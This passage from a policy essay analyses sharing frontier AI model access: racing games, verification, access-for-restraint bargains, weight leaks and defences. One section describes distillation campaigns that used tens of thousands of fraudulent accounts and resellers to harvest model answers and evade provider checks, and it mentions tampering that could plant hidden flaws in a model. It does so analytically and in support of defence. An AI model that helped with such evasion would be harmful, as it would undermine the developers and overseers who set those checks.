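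Whether helping a laggard is dangerous depends on the laggard. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when countries deploy technologies before they know how to make them safe, finds that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Access that helps such a laggard catch up therefore adds another risk-taker. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous, so narrowing the gap could make a desperate laggard less reckless.

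*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players in a simplified game about an AI race to develop less safely. Investors, lawyers and regulators restrain companies, so the game is only a rough guide to how companies would behave. Still, the result suggests that one developer's comfortable lead may not make everyone safe, because a developer that is behind may take more risks. Access to powerful models would also make the conduct of a race's eventual losers matter more for overall safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes a race more dangerous, because each side can leave more of the work of preventing a disaster to the other.

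Access can also increase the number of serious competitors. In the table above, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster in every column. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With many teams, the winner is then unlikely to be a weak one that cut corners. In Gan's model, each developer races harder when there are more of them. Giving access to one or two rivals that are already close could therefore be safer than giving it to many companies that would otherwise have dropped out.

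*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) examines the race to release models rather than the race to build them. In the paper, both companies release earlier when the first to release gets a larger share of the market. This suggests that access would delay releases if it made being first less valuable. But Qi calls the paper "preliminary and incomplete", and it assumes that a better model is always a safer one, which leaves out models that are dangerous because they are capable. The paper also finds that compulsory delays make released models worse, but this result depends on the assumption that developers stop improving a model when they announce it. Anthropic, by contrast, kept improving its safeguards between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

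### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Even developers that would all prefer to slow down need to know that the others are doing so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a constant danger of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They can agree to keep pace with safety research, but each can cheat by racing in secret. The other company sees a new model only after a delay, and by the time it responds, the cheating company has a lead it can keep.

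In a numerical case based on their formulas, keeping pace is worth 0.40 to each company. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival sees new models at once, so neither company cheats. If new models stay hidden for one unit of time, cheating is worth 0.41 and the agreement collapses. The break-even delay is 0.61. The units are arbitrary, but the way the answer changes with the danger is informative:

| Rate of disaster once AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which both can keep pace |
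|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None; both race |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

(The case assumes that a company's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1, future profits are discounted at rate 3, and safety advances at half of AI's top speed.)

Early access to each other's internal models can help companies avoid racing only if they think disaster is moderately likely. If they think it is unlikely, access won't stop them from racing, and if they think it is very likely, they can hold back without it. Even in the middle range, access makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if each company expects the other to race, both still will.

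Rivals could get this benefit without using each other's models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an independent evaluator working inside each company, such as METR, could report on the company's progress before release. This looks like a better way to slow the race than giving rivals access, because they would get the reassuring information without the tools that speed up research. The obstacle is that confidentiality prevents METR from freely telling one developer what another has.

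Transparency has a less obvious drawback when companies don't trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can each stop developing AI for good. The risk of disaster lasts until both have stopped. Each company learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and each suspects that its rival may be the kind that would never stop. A company that stops alone loses ground and still faces the danger its rival creates.

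In one of the paper's numerical cases, disaster comes after an average of one unit of time if the companies keep racing. Even if each is certain that the other is rational, both may race forever if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. Now suppose each company sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop:

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What can happen |
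|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 | Both race forever |
| Less than about 0.56 | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

A modest increase in transparency can break an agreement to stop that a large increase would support. When companies are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, waiting for proof is so dangerous that a company willing to stop would rather do so at an agreed time. If they learn somewhat faster, waiting is less dangerous, so each company waits for the other and neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only when they learn very quickly, because a willing rival will soon see it and follow.

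More trust also helps. If each company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and news takes one unit of time on average to arrive, the chance that two willing companies race forever is at most about 1.5% under the paper's formula. In the paper's model, stopping is permanent and removes all further danger. A real pause might end at any time, and existing AI models might still be dangerous.

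Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the lesson "trust, but verify" from the paper in his newsletter (*Import AI 468*). He argues that any slowdown will need ways to share information about AI development and to check that it is true, as nuclear arms control did. The paper's results at the extremes fit that argument, but the middle row of the table is a reason not to assume that more checking always helps.

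Using a rival's model shows what the rival can do now, but not whether it is training something better. A company that has stopped development and one that will finish its next model in three months look the same to anyone sending requests to their current models. Developers with access would learn that a rival was holding back only as months passed without a new model, and on these figures, learning this so slowly may not be enough to make anyone stop first.

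## Can access be exchanged for a promise to hold back?

A leading AI developer could let rivals use its models on condition that they adopt its safety rules or give up a dangerous line of research. Each side would then have to trust the other to keep the deal for years, with no court to enforce it.

### A bargain that enforces itself

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model such a deal between two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce one new unit of AI knowledge and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gains and the loser suffers in every later period. At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the laggard, which can use it safely because the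 leader has already tested it.

Without a deal, both states may race until one of them wins. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something short of transformative AI, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, cooperation ends for good, which game theorists call a grim trigger. Both states can gain from this because the leader is sure to win, the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing research, and only one state is causing accidents.

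In one of the paper's examples, a period of research costs 1. Each unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, which the two states split if both have it. Winning the race brings 1 per period and losing it costs 4. Suppose the leader has five units and the laggard three. Before research costs, the leader earns 3.15 per period and the laggard 1.35. If the leader then discovers a sixth unit and shares nothing, it earns 4.05. If it shares an older unit as agreed, it earns 3.6 and the laggard 1.8. The leader therefore gives up 0.45 per period by keeping its word, and in return the laggard stays out of the race.

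Whether each side finds this worthwhile depends on the gap. The table uses the paper's rules and numbers to show the total future value each side can expect, beyond the value of what it already knows.

| Gap | Laggard: accept or race | Leader: share or withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 or 1.7 | 28.2 or 24.9 | Laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 or −4.7 | 28.2 or 27.3 | Deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 or −8.2 | 28.2 or 28.7 | Leader stops sharing |

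(Research succeeds 40% of the time, and one in ten discoveries that extend the frontier is transformative. Each state's research causes accidents that cost both states 0.25 per period on average. Payoffs count 5% less for each period of delay.)

A laggard one step behind won't agree to hold back because its chance of winning is too good, and a leader three steps ahead won't keep providing access because it has too little to fear from a race. If the penalty for losing were 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap but the leader would always refuse, so higher stakes can make a deal easier.

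The upper limit on the gap doesn't always apply. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without compensation. And if accidents are harmful enough, the leader will compensate a laggard for no longer causing them, even if it has no hope of catching up.

### Why not just pay?

A single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments also fail, because the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap grows and the leader has less and less reason to pay. Eventually the leader may be able to stop paying without starting a race. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before that point, so the leader will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to the beginning, so neither signs the agreement. Sharing knowledge avoids this because the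 laggard keeps up and can always threaten to race again.

Stafford and Trager find that payments can still work, and that in some cases only payments do. Payments can work, for example, when discoveries are so rare that the leader will keep paying for a long time.

They also find that neither side needs to see everything the other does for the deal to work. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but making much use of the results would expose it, and so would an accident. If transformative AI is probably far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, cheating isn't worthwhile. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one unit on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, and the deal collapses.

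The paper's historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The first American and Soviet draft only barred other countries from getting the bomb. Several countries that could have built one within a decade objected, and the final version of 1968 promised them civilian nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than people predicted in the 1960s. But American protection of its allies also helped limit the spread, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb. The treaty shows that states will sign such a bargain, but it is weaker evidence that the bargain held them back.

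### When the leader can switch the payment off

A country that has learned to run a reactor keeps that knowledge if its supplier withdraws, but a country that loses access to an AI model on the leader's computers may keep little except what it made with the model. Stafford and Trager mention API access only in a footnote, as a way to compensate the laggard without telling it how the technology works, so API access is more like money than shared knowledge.

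In the example, suppose the leader starts two units ahead and makes five discoveries, and that using a unit through the leader's servers is worth as much as knowing it. If the leader has been sharing knowledge, it can withhold only the fifth unit, which gains it 0.45 per period and leaves the laggard three units behind. If it has been giving hosted access, it can cut off all five units, which gains it 2.25 per period and leaves the laggard seven units behind. Under hosted access, each discovery therefore gives the leader more to gain from breaking its promise and less to fear from doing so.

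Hosted access reduces the laggard's temptation to cheat. A laggard that secretly resumes research can lose everything it was receiving, and the leader hasn't given it much that would help it race. So hosted access protects the leader, but it leaves the laggard exposed if the leader cuts it off. Fees would help a little, since the leader would lose income by doing so. The laggard could also keep its researchers and computers ready to restart, but that would make it harder for the leader to tell a paused programme from a secret one.

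### Three versions for governments

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveys ways to spread AI's benefits between countries, including making those benefits conditional on safety standards. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government could offer allies monitored access to its best unreleased models.

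| Proposal | Leading states give | Other states give | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional benefit sharing | Use of models, computing power or a share of profits | Compliance with safety standards, or restraint in their own AI development | Undecided; monitoring would be part of the deal | The state could lose its benefits; no fixed penalty for a leader that reneges |
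| Chips for Peace | Subsidised models, computing power to run them, training or cash | Safety regulation, and controls on what reaches non-members | Inspectors from a central body, other members, and powerful states' intelligence services | Expulsion, and loss of AI chips and software |
| Monitored access for allies | Use of unreleased models under supervision | Action to stop weaponised AI from spreading | The US watches usage; an international body could check both sides | The US ends access; either side could forfeit assets held by a third party |

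Dennis and colleagues give three motives for benefit sharing: helping poorer economies grow, letting more countries shape their own technology, and advancing the leading states' foreign policy. Only the foreign policy motive clearly calls for a bargain, and a bargain can defeat the second motive, because a country that promises not to build competing models in return for access gives up some of the independence that sharing was meant to provide. A leading state could even restrict trade that would otherwise have gone ahead, then demand concessions for lifting the restriction.

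Access also gives a leader little to bargain with if anyone can buy it. When the GovAI report appeared, people in most countries could already download models nearly as good as the best. A leader must therefore offer models or permissions that aren't on general sale, and those are usually the ones it least wants to share.

O'Keefe's plan relies more on chips than on models. In 2024 the United States and its allies contributed over 90% of the value of the supply chain for advanced chips, so expulsion would have been damaging. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related scheme in which an international organisation certifies states that meet its standards, and certified states must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

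O'Keefe modelled the plan loosely on nuclear agreements, with chips in place of enriched uranium, but acknowledges that chips have far more harmless uses. He also warns that the plan will be much weaker if China builds its own chip industry and doesn't join. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as uranium, since smugglers move chips, better algorithms reduce the need for them, and controls encourage others to make substitutes. It adds that a single old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. These are strong objections to a permanent ban, but they matter less for a deal meant to last a few years, because even AI Frontiers accepts that export controls gain time.

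I find a different problem more serious.

O'Keefe wants benefits that a member loses if it defects, so that nobody can join, collect the technology and leave. But in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader doesn't renege because the laggard would keep what it has received. A coalition that could take back every benefit from departing members would therefore leave its members unprotected against the leader.

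*Sharing the AI Windfall* addresses part of this by separating benefits from power. Monitored access, perhaps to slowed-down or slightly older models, leaves the balance of power between states roughly unchanged. Such access may be enough to get an ally to police its own companies. Persuading China to stop its most advanced work would probably require giving it a share of power, such as a copy of the weights or a veto over how the United States uses its models. The piece also warns that states may speed up their AI programmes to have more to trade away. The table of gaps creates the same incentive, since a laggard three steps behind gets no deal but can get one by closing the gap to two.

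### Will the leader keep its word?

Promises of foreign aid are a discouraging precedent for promises of access. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target in 2023. A country that plans around promised access and then loses it may be worse off than if it had never had access.

Allies' access to frontier models was interrupted twice in 2026. European organisations had used Mythos for only ten days when the June ban on foreign users cut them off until July (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*, 2026). The US Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). In September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan (*White House wants US review before UK AI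 Security Institute tests*, 2026). By 11 October it was reversing its block on British testing, according to press reports cited by Butcher (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Both interruptions were short, but a few weeks is a long time for a country that needs the model to defend its power grid.

A leader can also break its promise without cutting anyone off, by keeping its best model secret. To prevent this, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a top American lab with a top Chinese one, with funding from both governments and a roughly equal split of the computing power for running its models. Each country's researchers would then see the work for themselves. This works only while the joint lab stays ahead of any secret project, so both governments would have to put most of their resources into it.

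*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it wouldn't crush them if AI gave it the power to. It could send costly signals, which a state planning to break its word would be reluctant to send, or give foreclosure guarantees, which make breaking its word difficult or impossible. For model access, a foreclosure guarantee might be a copy running in the ally's own data centre, beyond the leader's reach. But the leader could then no longer punish the ally for a breach. Penalties agreed in advance may not help either if the leader's AI eventually makes it too strong for any penalty to matter.

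States that doubt the promise can look for substitutes. An executive at Cohere, an AI company that stands to benefit if they do, told Axios that governments will "build around what we can't" get from the United States. The think tank ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, at a fraction of the price. They are a weaker substitute for a model like Mythos, which is valuable to defenders because it is among the best.

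Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want middle-sized countries to pool their chips, energy and researchers and train frontier models together. Europe has about a tenth of the United States' AI computing power, and nobody has yet shown that the newest methods for training across distant data centres work at the largest scale. But a credible joint project would give Europe more bargaining power, because the United States would lose more by cutting Europe off.

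A deal that required Europe to abandon such a project would take away that protection. Stafford and Trager suggest a compromise in which the laggard may continue research in related areas, as long as the research doesn't come too close to the forbidden technology. Countries without nuclear weapons have a similar right to study civilian nuclear power. For AI, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as too close, which is harder when the same general-purpose model can serve both a hospital and an army.

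## Can people who are allowed to use a model copy it?

A developer that hosts its model can cut off a user at any moment, but it can't take back what the user has already obtained. Capability can spread beyond the developer's control in four main ways. Someone can take the weights, which gives them the whole model. A rival can use distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. Knowledge of how the developer built the model can leak. Every user also keeps what they made with the model, such as code, discoveries and data.

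| What escapes | What the taker gains | What the taker lacks | Cost to the taker | Effect of ending access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The complete model, with safeguards they can remove | Later updates and the developer's surrounding software | A break-in, or almost nothing after a public leak, plus hardware to run the model | None |
| Answers used for distillation | Some of the model's skills, in a model of their own | Skills they didn't sample, and often the model's reasoning | Fees for the answers, plus a capable model and the computing power to train it | Stops new answers, but the old ones and the trained model remain |
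| Methods | Know-how for building a similar model | The finished model | Often little to obtain, but a full training run to use | None, though know-how goes out of date |
| Products of use | Finished code, discoveries and data | The ability to produce more | The ordinary price of access | Stops further work, but finished work remains |

### When the weights get out

The best-known loss of model weights is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, which spread through BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, blames human and technical errors and weak protection, and so classes the leak as accidental exposure rather than theft. The effect on Meta was much the same as if the weights had been stolen.

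Meta had given the weights to outsiders, so the leak is poor evidence of how hard it would be to steal weights from a developer's own servers. Hurel and colleagues cite research that lists dozens of ways to attack weights, but their own example of model theft is distillation rather than breaking into a server.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that safeguards did little to hinder the institute's tests of the hacking skills of recent open-weight models. But anyone who has a model's weights also needs hardware to run it. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). A government or a large company could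 obtain that hardware. Most individuals would have to pay someone else to host the model, which is easy if the maker has published the weights and presumably much harder if the weights are stolen.

### Learning from the answers

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model. The practice is legal and common, and AI companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, describes an academic example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to train one of Alibaba's models further. They could then reuse the answers without going back to OpenAI.

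Companies have done this on a far larger scale, and in breach of the teacher model's terms of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and caught MiniMax collecting data before MiniMax had released the model it was training. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Reuters.

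The answers themselves are cheap. Suppose each exchange produced 1,000 tokens of output and the buyers paid $50 per million tokens, which is what Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1. The 16 million exchanges would then have cost

$$16\text{ million}\times 1{,}000\times\frac{50}{1\text{ million}}=800{,}000\text{ dollars}.$$

On the same assumptions, the bill for each company would be:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Illustrative cost |
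|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | $7,500 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | $170,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | $650,000 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | $1.44 million |

The length of the answers affects the total more than the price per token. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, which would lower the $800,000 to $640,000. But Moonshot and MiniMax wanted examples of long coding tasks, and at 10,000 tokens per exchange the total would be $8 million.

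Even $8 million is small beside the cost of training a frontier model. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and today's best models have probably cost far more. DeepSeek gave a much lower figure, $5.6 million, for its V3 model. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) called that figure misleading because it left out the true cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained by distillation. At the prices above, though, even ten billion tokens would have cost only $500,000, so paying for the answers would hardly have changed DeepSeek's total. Distillation saves the unknown and probably much larger expense of producing equally good training data without a teacher.

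### Why the answers aren't enough

Spending $800,000 on answers isn't enough to produce a frontier model, because the student model must already be capable. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the 16 billion in the example are about 0.1% of that. Nearly all of the student's information about language and the world must therefore come from training that its developer pays for separately.

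The answers also leave out much of what the teacher can do. They cover only the questions someone asked, and each is one of many responses the teacher might have given, usually without the probabilities it assigned to the others. Developers also increasingly hide the reasoning a model works through before it answers. A student trained on a narrow range of answers may do well on tests of the same kind and badly elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear" to match American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

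Another weakness of imitation is that on long tasks, a student that has only seen a teacher's successful work will eventually make a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, and then it has no example of what to do next. Developers deal with this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. Anthropic found that distillers were using Claude for this too, by having it write practice tasks and grade answers. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it isn't limited to imitating Claude. But it has to make an enormous number of attempts, which requires advanced chips.

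### How much does distillation explain?

In September, the US agencies accused six companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They described it as the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, according to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*.

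There is a good deal of evidence that distillation took place. Anthropic used technical records to match accounts to named companies, and says other firms saw the same actors on their own platforms. The agencies list which American models each company used and for what. But their list has at least one error. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025.

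It is much harder to know how much the answers improved the Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The online journal Just Security takes a middle position, arguing that engineering alone did not produce China's gains in efficiency.

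Kimi K3 is a useful test of these claims. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and suspended it for part of that time. That is almost certainly too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so Fable's answers probably influenced only the final stages of training, though those stages can matter a lot for coding and other practical skills. The timing fits the view of the AI newsletter Interconnects, which credits K3 mainly to Moonshot's success in scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments.

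Everyone quoted here also has an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and its February report argued that distillation made those limits more necessary. People close to Chinese developers would naturally prefer to credit their engineers. Distillation probably contributed a good deal, since developers would be unlikely to do it on the scale Anthropic describes if it didn't help. Showing that it was the main cause would require a comparison with similar models trained without it, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies have offered one.

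### What people learn and what they make

Methods usually leak through employees and contractors, and ordinary customers see little of how a model is made. Hurel and colleagues describe two cases. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software behind the company's AI supercomputers. In a smaller case, a contractor left a list of websites for use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models in a folder that anyone could open. Hurel and colleagues use the term "capability reconstruction" for rebuilding a model from knowledge of how its maker trained it. Anyone who does this still has to pay for chips, data and a training run, but can skip some of the failed experiments that preceded the original model. A developer can't make people forget a method, but it can hope to develop a better one before a rival finishes using the one that leaked.

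What people make with a model is different, because they are given access in order to make it. When a Glasswing partner repairs its software with Mythos, the repair keeps working after the partner's access ends. Code that an ordinary start-up writes with a model also keeps working, and the start-up's staff or another company's model can go on maintaining it.

Rival developers can use such products to make further AI progress. According to the US agencies, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to write and refine software for its own internal work. Banning MiniMax's accounts would stop it from getting more help, but it would keep any training software it had already built. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to train competing models, but this restriction is hard to enforce when the output is code inside another company.

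This also affects the bargains between states that Stafford and Trager describe. A country that has used its hosted access to write software, make discoveries or train a smaller model loses less if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has more reason to limit what it offers.

### Deeper access, different risks

Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access would help someone carry out various attacks. "High" means that the access is a main route to the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. The ratings most relevant to copying, plus those for tampering, are:

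| Kind of access | Stealing or distilling the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Low | Not applicable |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Seeing training data | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Seeing test results | Not applicable | Medium | Low |
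| Reaching the computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium |

Most customers can only ask a model questions, so they can distil it by training another model on its answers, but they can't take its weights. The risk of theft rises from medium to high for someone who can read the model's internals, because these can include the weights. The paper rates the power to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access overall, because someone could use it to plant a hidden flaw or remove safeguards for every later user. Access to the training data carries a high risk that someone will reconstruct the model, even if they have no access to the model itself. A developer that wants to limit copying therefore has to consider what each kind of access reveals, as well as how far it reaches into the model.

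The ratings came from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and the paper calls them indicative. Google, which makes frontier models, supported the project. The matrix covers only evaluators, who are few and usually work under contract. It rates how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Among customers, the number of users can matter more than how much access each one has. Anthropic's models are probably at greater risk of being copied by 24,000 fraudulent accounts with "medium" access than by a handful of vetted METR staff who can see much more.

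For evaluators, Hurel and colleagues recommend controls such as secure environments from which nobody can export the weights, and logins that expire automatically when the work ends. Some honest evaluators won't be able to use their own tools in a locked environment, but for a small, known group, that seems a reasonable trade-off for deeper access.

### Defences and who pays for them

Developers can't put millions of customers in locked rooms, so they mostly try to make distillation more expensive. Even imperfect identity checks do this. If a stricter check added $50 to the cost of each fake account, 24,000 accounts would cost another $1.2 million, which is more than the answers cost in the earlier example. Honest users would lose time, about 830,000 hours in total if ten million of them each spent five minutes on the same check. Anthropic says distillers most often exploited the routes meant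 for students, security researchers and start-ups, and it has tightened verification there. These outsiders tend to have the least money and the shortest track records.

Usage limits work less well than one might expect. Alibaba's alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and involved 28.8 million exchanges, or about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Some accounts were no doubt much more active than the average, but a limit low enough to catch the typical one would also stop many honest customers. If the limit were halved, the distiller could make the same number of exchanges by opening twice as many accounts.

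Hiding a model's reasoning deprives distillers of valuable training material. DeepSeek is struggling with this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The protection is incomplete because a user can still ask the model to explain an answer it has already given, and Anthropic says DeepSeek did this on a large scale. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached its conclusion, and outside safety researchers lose one of their best sources of evidence about its behaviour.

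Companies can also use classifiers to look for signs of distillation. Tens of thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill, spread over hundreds of coordinated accounts, look very different from normal use. The US agencies suggest watching for accounts that are active 24 hours a day or reach their usage limit as soon as they are opened. A legitimate company that runs automated agents overnight may do both. As with the misuse filters, most of the flagged accounts could belong to honest users. Comparing accounts across several companies would make detection more accurate, but it would require them to share customer information.

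How a developer treats flagged accounts matters as much as the error rate. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the agencies' advice that providers can give suspected distillers shallower reasoning, an inconsistent style or a weaker model, and can alter the answers of confirmed ones, without telling them. Secrecy makes sense against distillers, who would otherwise move to another account. But an honest customer flagged by mistake gets worse help without being told, and so has no reason to appeal.

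Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, who work at the security firm Hacktron, write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that they would rather have a model that openly refuses security work than one that quietly gets worse at it. Their complaint is about security safeguards, but hidden defences against distillation could harm users in the same way. Anthropic gave up silent limits on one kind of request after criticism in June, so the agencies are asking developers to return to a practice that has already lost one of them its users' trust. Silent changes are easier to defend once a developer has confirmed the distillation than when it only suspects it.

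American law gives developers limited help. According to Osmonbekov (2026), current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and Anthropic has asked the government for more protection.

### How long does a lead last?

An open-weight model that matches a restricted one ends the first group's head start, whether or not its maker used distillation. The latest estimate of how soon that happens is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures how many days open-weight models took to reach closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

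Other estimates are mostly longer. In September, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each model could complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure was close to the four months estimated by the research group Epoch AI. For hacking skills, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that Epoch put the gap between Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months.

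The lag depends partly on the skill. Interconnects noted that Kimi K3 ranked third on a general index of intelligence, behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The choice of test matters too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of tests for all models, because each test reflects the period in which it was designed.

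These figures all measure how long catching up took in the past. If a closed model suddenly improves, the measured lag in days stays the same until someone matches the improvement, which may take much longer than last time. On one index in late November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Raschka's 93 days is how long K3.1 Pro took to reach an earlier level, and it doesn't show when an open-weight model will reach Fable 5.2's. AISI gives the same warning about Mythos Preview, whose jump in hacking ability was among the largest it had seen.

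Defenders with early access have only until the lag ends to fix flaws. In the earlier illustration with ten flaws, each with a 20% chance of repair per week, defenders would have a 59% chance of fixing them all in 93 days, an 81% chance in four months and a 99% chance in seven. The best exclusive window in that example was 24 weeks when delay did little harm. A lag of 93 days would end that window more than ten weeks early, however carefully the developer controlled its own model.

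*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concluded in June that restricting Mythos no longer made much sense because open-weight models had closed the gap. The later tests by AISI and its American counterpart don't support that. A lead of a few months won't keep a capability from attackers permanently, but going by the figures above, it gives defenders enough time to fix most of their flaws.

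A developer may be able to lengthen its lead by delaying general release, since distillers can't easily open thousands of accounts on a model reserved for a few dozen organisations. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Delaying general release postpones that kind of copying, though rivals can still learn from the developer's weaker public models and do their own research.

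Tom's Hardware reported that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to about nine months as developers hide more reasoning and strengthen their defences against distillation. The United States has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. Both changes came around the same time, so a wider gap wouldn't show how much the defences had contributed.

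## Must a developer treat competing outsiders equally?

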